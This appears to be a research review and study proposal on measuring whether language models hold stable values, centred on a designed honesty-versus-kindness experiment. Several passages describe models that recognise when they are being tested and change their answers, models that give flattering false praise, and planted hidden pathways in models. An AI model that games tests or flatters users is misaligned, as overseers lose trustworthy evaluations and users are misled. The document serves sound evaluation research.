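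According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), common interventions produce hidden states unlike those from ordinary inputs. This can be harmless, or it can activate hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026) studied the harmful cases in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. In four language models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then trained directions to change the models' answers. On a task about "he" and "she", 81 to 100 percent of successful patches relied mainly on planted pathways when those pathways involved unusual activity in individual neurons.

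On the same task, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to the model's normal hidden states than other successful patches, so similarity to those states did not reveal the problem. A more useful method restricted later neurons to their normal range and checked how much of the decision remained, but it often missed pathways in which every neuron stayed within that range.

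In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this method flagged at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30 percent of successes on a grammar task when Liu and Chen kept the trained direction away from both the main directions of variation and the direction that normally carried the answer. The risk is probably greatest when researchers train a direction to produce an effect, because the training rewards any way of producing it. A direction computed as the difference between two averages isn't trained this way, but adding it at high strength can still push a model into states it would not otherwise reach.

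## What study would support a claim of a stable value?

A study could support the claim by showing that a model keeps the same priority when the wording, topic, role and conversation change, and that its hidden states both predict and influence its choices. Researchers have to study behaviour first, because they can't tell whether a similarity score or a probe measures a value until they know which choices it ought to predict.

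### How stable are the values that models express?

Zhang and colleagues put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to each of 106 models in 625 contexts, which combined five levels each of economic conditions, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. They converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values, which gave each model a cloud of points with a centre and a spread.

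Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most with context, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Asking the models to reason step by step made them about 12 percent less sensitive to context overall, but 13 percent more sensitive to descriptions of risk. In 11 of 21 representative models, answers varied less across contexts than they did among people in any national group. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because one person's answers to the same questions in many situations would also vary less than a whole country's.

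Two years earlier, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, gave 21 models a values questionnaire after short conversations about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess. They measured two kinds of stability:

- Ipsative stability is high if a model ranks its own values in the same order after different conversations.
- Rank-order stability is high if the characters a model plays keep the same order on one value, so that Gandalf, for example, always scores higher on benevolence than some other character.

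When models were given no persona, ipsative stability ranged from 0.84 in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to 0.17 in Llama-2-70B, and was lower still in some models. When Mixtral played fictional characters, its rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, but its ipsative stability hardly changed. The characters had drifted towards a similar set of priorities, but each still ranked its own values consistently.

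Instructions can also wear off. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers told a model once, on the first turn, how much weight to give benevolence, and the effect faded over 100 turns. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found much less change. By its strict measure, 1.9 percent of the personas simulated by GPT-4o and 6.4 percent of those simulated by Gemma-4-E4B changed their value position. But the study measured change from each persona's first two conversations, so a persona that started with the wrong values and kept them would still count as stable.

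### The gap between stated values and choices

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses a distinction from economics between a model's stated preferences (the principles it endorses in general terms) and its revealed preferences (the patterns in its decisions in concrete situations).

The values a model reports often differ from those its choices express. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a values questionnaire and 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on requests for advice on Reddit, where each option expressed a different value. The correlation between a model's questionnaire scores and its choices averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people. These figures are imprecise because each correlation covers only ten values. For a single model or person, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.32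 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

The ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that training has given the models the same values. However, the models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with people's average choices. The options that expressed some values may have been better advice, in which case the agreement is weak evidence of anyone's priorities.

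*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values that four models said they would encourage in a situation with those in the advice they then wrote. The models scored 0.44 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and random answers scored about 0.3. Reasoning before replying lowered the score for three of the four models. The scoring counted a value missing from the advice as neutral, so a model lost points if it endorsed security but had no reason to mention it.

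The size of the gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with how they ranked them through choices in dilemmas. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions, the correlation for Llama-3.1-405B rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, because only its clear preferences counted. When they could also answer that way in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, which rarely chose a side.

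Some evidence links models' stated values to their behavior. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that models that assign more utility to honest outcomes lie less often, although the correlation is only moderate. A questionnaire can therefore suggest which value to study, but the study should measure choices.

### Why stable choices are not enough

Suppose that over hundreds of conversations, a model tells every user who shares a weak poem that the poem is weak. The model may put honesty before kindness, but there are other explanations.

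A model may criticise a weak poem because the system prompt asks for frank feedback. It may also have a harsh style and criticise strong poems just as readily. Or it may recognise a test of honesty and behave differently when the request looks real. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that models can recognise the trait being measured from the wording of standard questionnaires and give socially desirable answers. Ordinary user requests contained far fewer such cues.

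A good study therefore has to create situations where these explanations predict different choices. The rest of this section describes one such study, about conflicts between honesty and kindness.

### Defining honesty and its rivals

For this study, a model puts honesty ahead of users' feelings if it gives them its real assessment of their work even when false praise would upset them less. A gentle reply can still be honest, so the researchers would score warmth separately.

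Honesty also comes in degrees. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that a speaker who misleads without lying is less dishonest than an outright liar, and that deliberate obscurity counts against honesty. A simple label of "lie" or "no lie" would miss this, so the study uses a scale:

1. In a separate conversation that doesn't mention the author, the model rates the work from one to five stars.
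2. The user then presents the work as their own and asks what the model thinks.
3. Judges who see only the reply estimate how many stars the model would give.
4. The inflation is the judges' estimate minus the model's own rating.

If the model privately rates a poem two stars and its reply suggests four, the reply inflates the rating by two stars. A reply counts as honest if the two ratings differ by less than one star. The study compares the reply with the model's own rating because a model that privately rates a bad poem highly and then praises it has poor taste but isn't lying.

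The model also has to understand the situation. *TactfulToM* (2025) reports that models often fail to identify the kind motive behind a white lie unless the answer options state it. Before the main study, the researchers would ask the model in fresh conversations how each reply would affect the user, and drop any dilemma it misunderstood.

### Sixty dilemmas in matched pairs

The researchers write 60 dilemmas, ten on each of six topics, such as poems, cooking, business plans and computer code. They could take ideas from existing collections, such as the one *AntiPaSTO* (2026) uses, which labels actions for honesty and avoidance of conflict. New dilemmas are safer than published ones, which a model may have seen in training.

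Each dilemma has two versions with the same user message. The work is weak in one version, so honesty and kindness conflict, and strong in the other, so they don't. A harsh model would criticise the work in both versions, and a flattering model would praise it in both. Only a model whose replies follow its own ratings would criticise the weak work and praise the strong work.

The dilemmas also vary in how much the truth matters. The user might have already given the poem away, be about to read it at a wedding, or be about to pay for 500 printed copies. Many models should switch from kindness to honesty as the stakes rise, which provides the examples of both choices needed to train a readout. If the priority is stable, the switch should happen at about the same stakes each time. The case where the user has already given the poem away also helps separate honesty from helpfulness, because criticism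 can no longer improve the outcome.

Everything else varies independently:

| Factor | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Wording | Two phrasings of the request, neither of which mentions honesty or tact |
| Role | Default assistant, warm old friend, strict examiner |
| Turn | The dilemma comes at turn 1, 10 or 30 |
| Instruction | None, honesty first, kindness first |

Every combination occurs once, which gives 60 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 19,440 conversations per model. Each conversation contains only one dilemma, so an earlier choice can't affect a later one. The turns before the dilemma are about coding in half the conversations and about the user's emotions in the other half, because Lu and colleagues found much more persona drift in emotional conversations than in coding ones.

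The researchers also need to keep the reasoning setting fixed or treat it as another factor, because *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning made models more honest.

### Measuring the trade-off

Percentages of honest replies are easy to understand, but they depend on how hard the dilemmas are. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, estimated the weights behind the choices instead. In their scenarios, someone asks for an opinion on a cake, a poem or a presentation. The model learns how many stars the speaker would really give it and chooses among eight replies, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". They then fit a formula from research on human politeness:

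P(reply) ∝ exp(α × U)

U = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Information is the logarithm of the probability that a listener would infer the true rating. Kindness is the number of stars the listener would expect on average. Impression measures how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The number α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best reply.

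Suppose the true rating is one star. After hearing "bad", a listener gives one star a probability of 0.5 and expects 1.5 stars on average. After hearing "good", the listener gives one star a probability of 0.05 and expects 4 stars on average. With α = 3 and no weight on impression, a speaker with weights of 0.8 for information and 0.2 for kindness picks "bad" over "good" 98 percent of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the speaker picks "bad" 15 percent of the time.

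If the value is stable, the fitted weights should stay about the same across topics, roles and turns. Murthy and colleagues found that telling models to be informative or to make someone feel good shifted the weights a great deal in the expected directions, and more than the same goals shifted people's. A study of whether a value is stable therefore has to estimate the weights both with and without an instruction.

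### Predicting choices from hidden states

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, come close to the internal half of this design. They wrote requests that set two values against each other, then reversed the priority in the system prompt without changing the request. In three Qwen2.5 models, a readout from the last prompt token predicted whether the reply would violate the stated priority with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88, compared with about 0.7 for a classifier that used only the text. On requests without a priority instruction, the readout scored 0.73 to 0.79 and the text classifier scored 0.47 to 0.54. The text classifier only counted words, so a stronger one might narrow the gap.

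The pair of values closest to honesty and kindness was honesty and wellbeing. In several models, the instruction alone predicted the outcomes for this pair so well that Che and Wu excluded the pair from their main prediction tests. A readout fitted to such data could succeed just by detecting the instruction.

The proposed study therefore fits its readout only to conversations without an instruction. The training set has 40 × 3 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 480 conversations, using only weak work, four topics, one wording, two roles and turns 1 and 10. The researchers sample several replies to each conversation, so each hidden state is paired with a rate of honest replies instead of a single label. They then test the readout on the topics, wording, role and turn left out of training, first one at a time and then together.

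High stakes make honesty more likely, so a readout could score well by detecting talk of money. The researchers calculate the readout's accuracy separately at each level of stakes and compare it with that of a strong text classifier. They also check whether raw cosine similarity between turns 1 and 30 predicts which choices stay the same. If it doesn't, the similarity isn't a measure of this value's stability, even when it is high.

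### Intervening at several turns

Just before the model replies at turns 1, 10 and 30, the researchers steer it both ways along the fitted direction, and along random vectors of the same length. At the same points, they also patch in the projection from a conversation where the model chose differently.

Repeating them matters because early success may not last. Liscio and colleagues found that steering towards a value often faded or reversed within ten turns, especially when it worked against the model's usual preference. They summarised each conversation with two numbers, where Aₜ is the score for one value minus the score for its rival at turn t:

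average effect = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T) / T

net drift = A_T − A₁

If the scores over four turns are 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the average effect is +0.25 and the net drift is −1.5. The average alone would suggest success, although the rival value is ahead by the fourth turn.

### Five hypotheses and their predictions

The researchers write down what each hypothesis predicts before they collect any data. The numbers in this table are invented to show the logic. In every row, the model starts at 80 percent honest replies to weak work when it acts as the default assistant, the topic is familiar, and it is instructed to put honesty first. Each of the next three columns changes one of these conditions.

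| Hypothesis | Honest replies without the instruction | Honest replies on a new topic | Honest replies in a new role | Raw similarity, turns 1 and 30 | Readout AUROC on new topics | Change from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value | 78% | 79% | 77% | 0.93 | 0.80 | +25 points |
| Prompt following | 45% | 79% | 78% | 0.93 | 0.55 | +5 points |
| Topic tracking | 79% | 50% | 78% | 0.93 | 0.55 | +5 points |
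| Role play | 78% | 79% | 45% | 0.93 | 0.80 | +25 points |
| Geometric artefact | Any | Any | Any | 0.93 | 0.50 | +2 points |

Raw similarity is the same in every row, so it can't distinguish between these hypotheses. Removing the instruction distinguishes a stable value from prompt following, changing the topic distinguishes it from topic tracking, and changing the role distinguishes it from role play. The readout and steering can't distinguish a stable value from role play, because a model could represent and use the priorities of whichever character it is playing.

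Hidden-state similarity can be a geometric artefact however the model behaves. A model could keep its priority in all three behavioural tests even if the readout performed at chance and steering had no more effect than steering along a random direction. The behavioural results would then support a stable preference in behaviour, but the hidden-state measure would have added no evidence.

Real results will probably be less clear. If removing the instruction lowered the share of honest replies from 80 to 62 percent, the instruction would explain some of the honesty but perhaps not all. If the share fell only when the model played the old friend, the researchers could still claim that honesty is a stable priority of the default assistant, a narrower claim than one about the model as a whole.

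### What counts as one observation

The 19,440 conversations are not 19,440 independent tests, because all the conversations about one dilemma have a lot in common. *GYROval* gives the standard correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of observations per dilemma and ρ is the correlation between them. With 324 conversations per dilemma and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 65.6, so for estimating an overall average, the 19,440 conversations give about as much information as 296 independent ones. Tokens, pairs of hidden states, and turns in the same conversation are even less independent. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* warns against pooling turns from the same conversation.

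The simplest solution is to calculate one result per dilemma and treat the 60 dilemmas as the sample. *GYROval* gives a minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors that allow for such grouping. Standard errors that ignore the grouping can be much too small; *evalci* (2026) cites work in which the correct ones were more than three times as large.

The study should report its main effects as percentage-point changes in honest replies, with an uncertainty interval, so that readers can judge whether a change of 3 or 30 points matters. It should also report the correlation across dilemmas between results at turn 1 and turn 30, because an average can hide opposite changes, as it did in the steering studies.

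### Testing for "no change"

A claim of stability is a claim that something did not change much, and an ordinary significance test can't support it. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, a small enough evaluation will fail to detect any difference at all. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest change that would matter, m, and then testing whether the data rule out changes that large. The method uses two one-sided tests, which have to reject both of these possibilities:

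change ≤ −m and change ≥ +m

This is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. Suppose that m is 10 points, honest replies fall by 3 points between turns 1 and 30, and the change has a standard deviation of 20 points across dilemmas:

| Dilemmas | Average fall | 90% interval for the fall | Significant change? | Change within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
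| 15 | 3 points | −6.1 to 12.1 | No | Not shown |
| 60 | 3 points | −1.3 to 7.3 | No | Yes |

Neither study finds a significant change, but only the larger one supports a claim of stability.

The researchers have to choose the margin in advance and justify it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points. Here, a pilot could measure how far an instruction to put kindness first lowers honesty. If honesty fell by 40 points, a 10-point margin would be a quarter of a clearly noticeable drop.

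Passing this test isn't enough, because a model that chose at random would also be very stable, at around 50 percent. The study must also show that honest replies become more common as the stakes rise, and that the model praises strong work.

### Replication across models

Studying one model is enough to support a claim about that model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that all the responses from one version share the same weights and training history, so more conversations can't show whether another model has the same value. For a general claim, each model counts as one observation. According to *GYROval*, significance tests on panels of 11 to 20 models give false positives 8 to 12 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

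The models should also come from different developers and include several sizes, but they may still not be fully independent, since developers train on overlapping data. Ideally, researchers would settle on an analysis using one model, repeat it unchanged on the others, and report every model's results separately.

### What outsiders can test

Outside researchers can run the whole study on open-weight models. *Think Before You Lie* used models from the Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and OLMo-3 families. With OLMo, they can also compare the base model with versions from later stages of training. They can also train small models themselves, as Murthy and colleagues did with eight combinations of model, feedback data and training method. In those runs, the weights on honesty and kindness changed most in the first quarter of preference training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the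 feedback data.

Outsiders can usually run only the behavioural half of such a study on closed models. They can vary the dilemmas and their own instructions, but they can't record or change hidden states or remove the company's system prompt.

A developer could run the internal tests on versions of these models from before and after the training meant to make them honest. It could also search the training data for similar dilemmas and check, with suitable privacy protections, whether the model makes the same choices in real conversations. Checking real conversations would be the best way to find out whether the model acts differently when it recognizes a test, because even a realistic dilemma may contain clues that a researcher wrote it.
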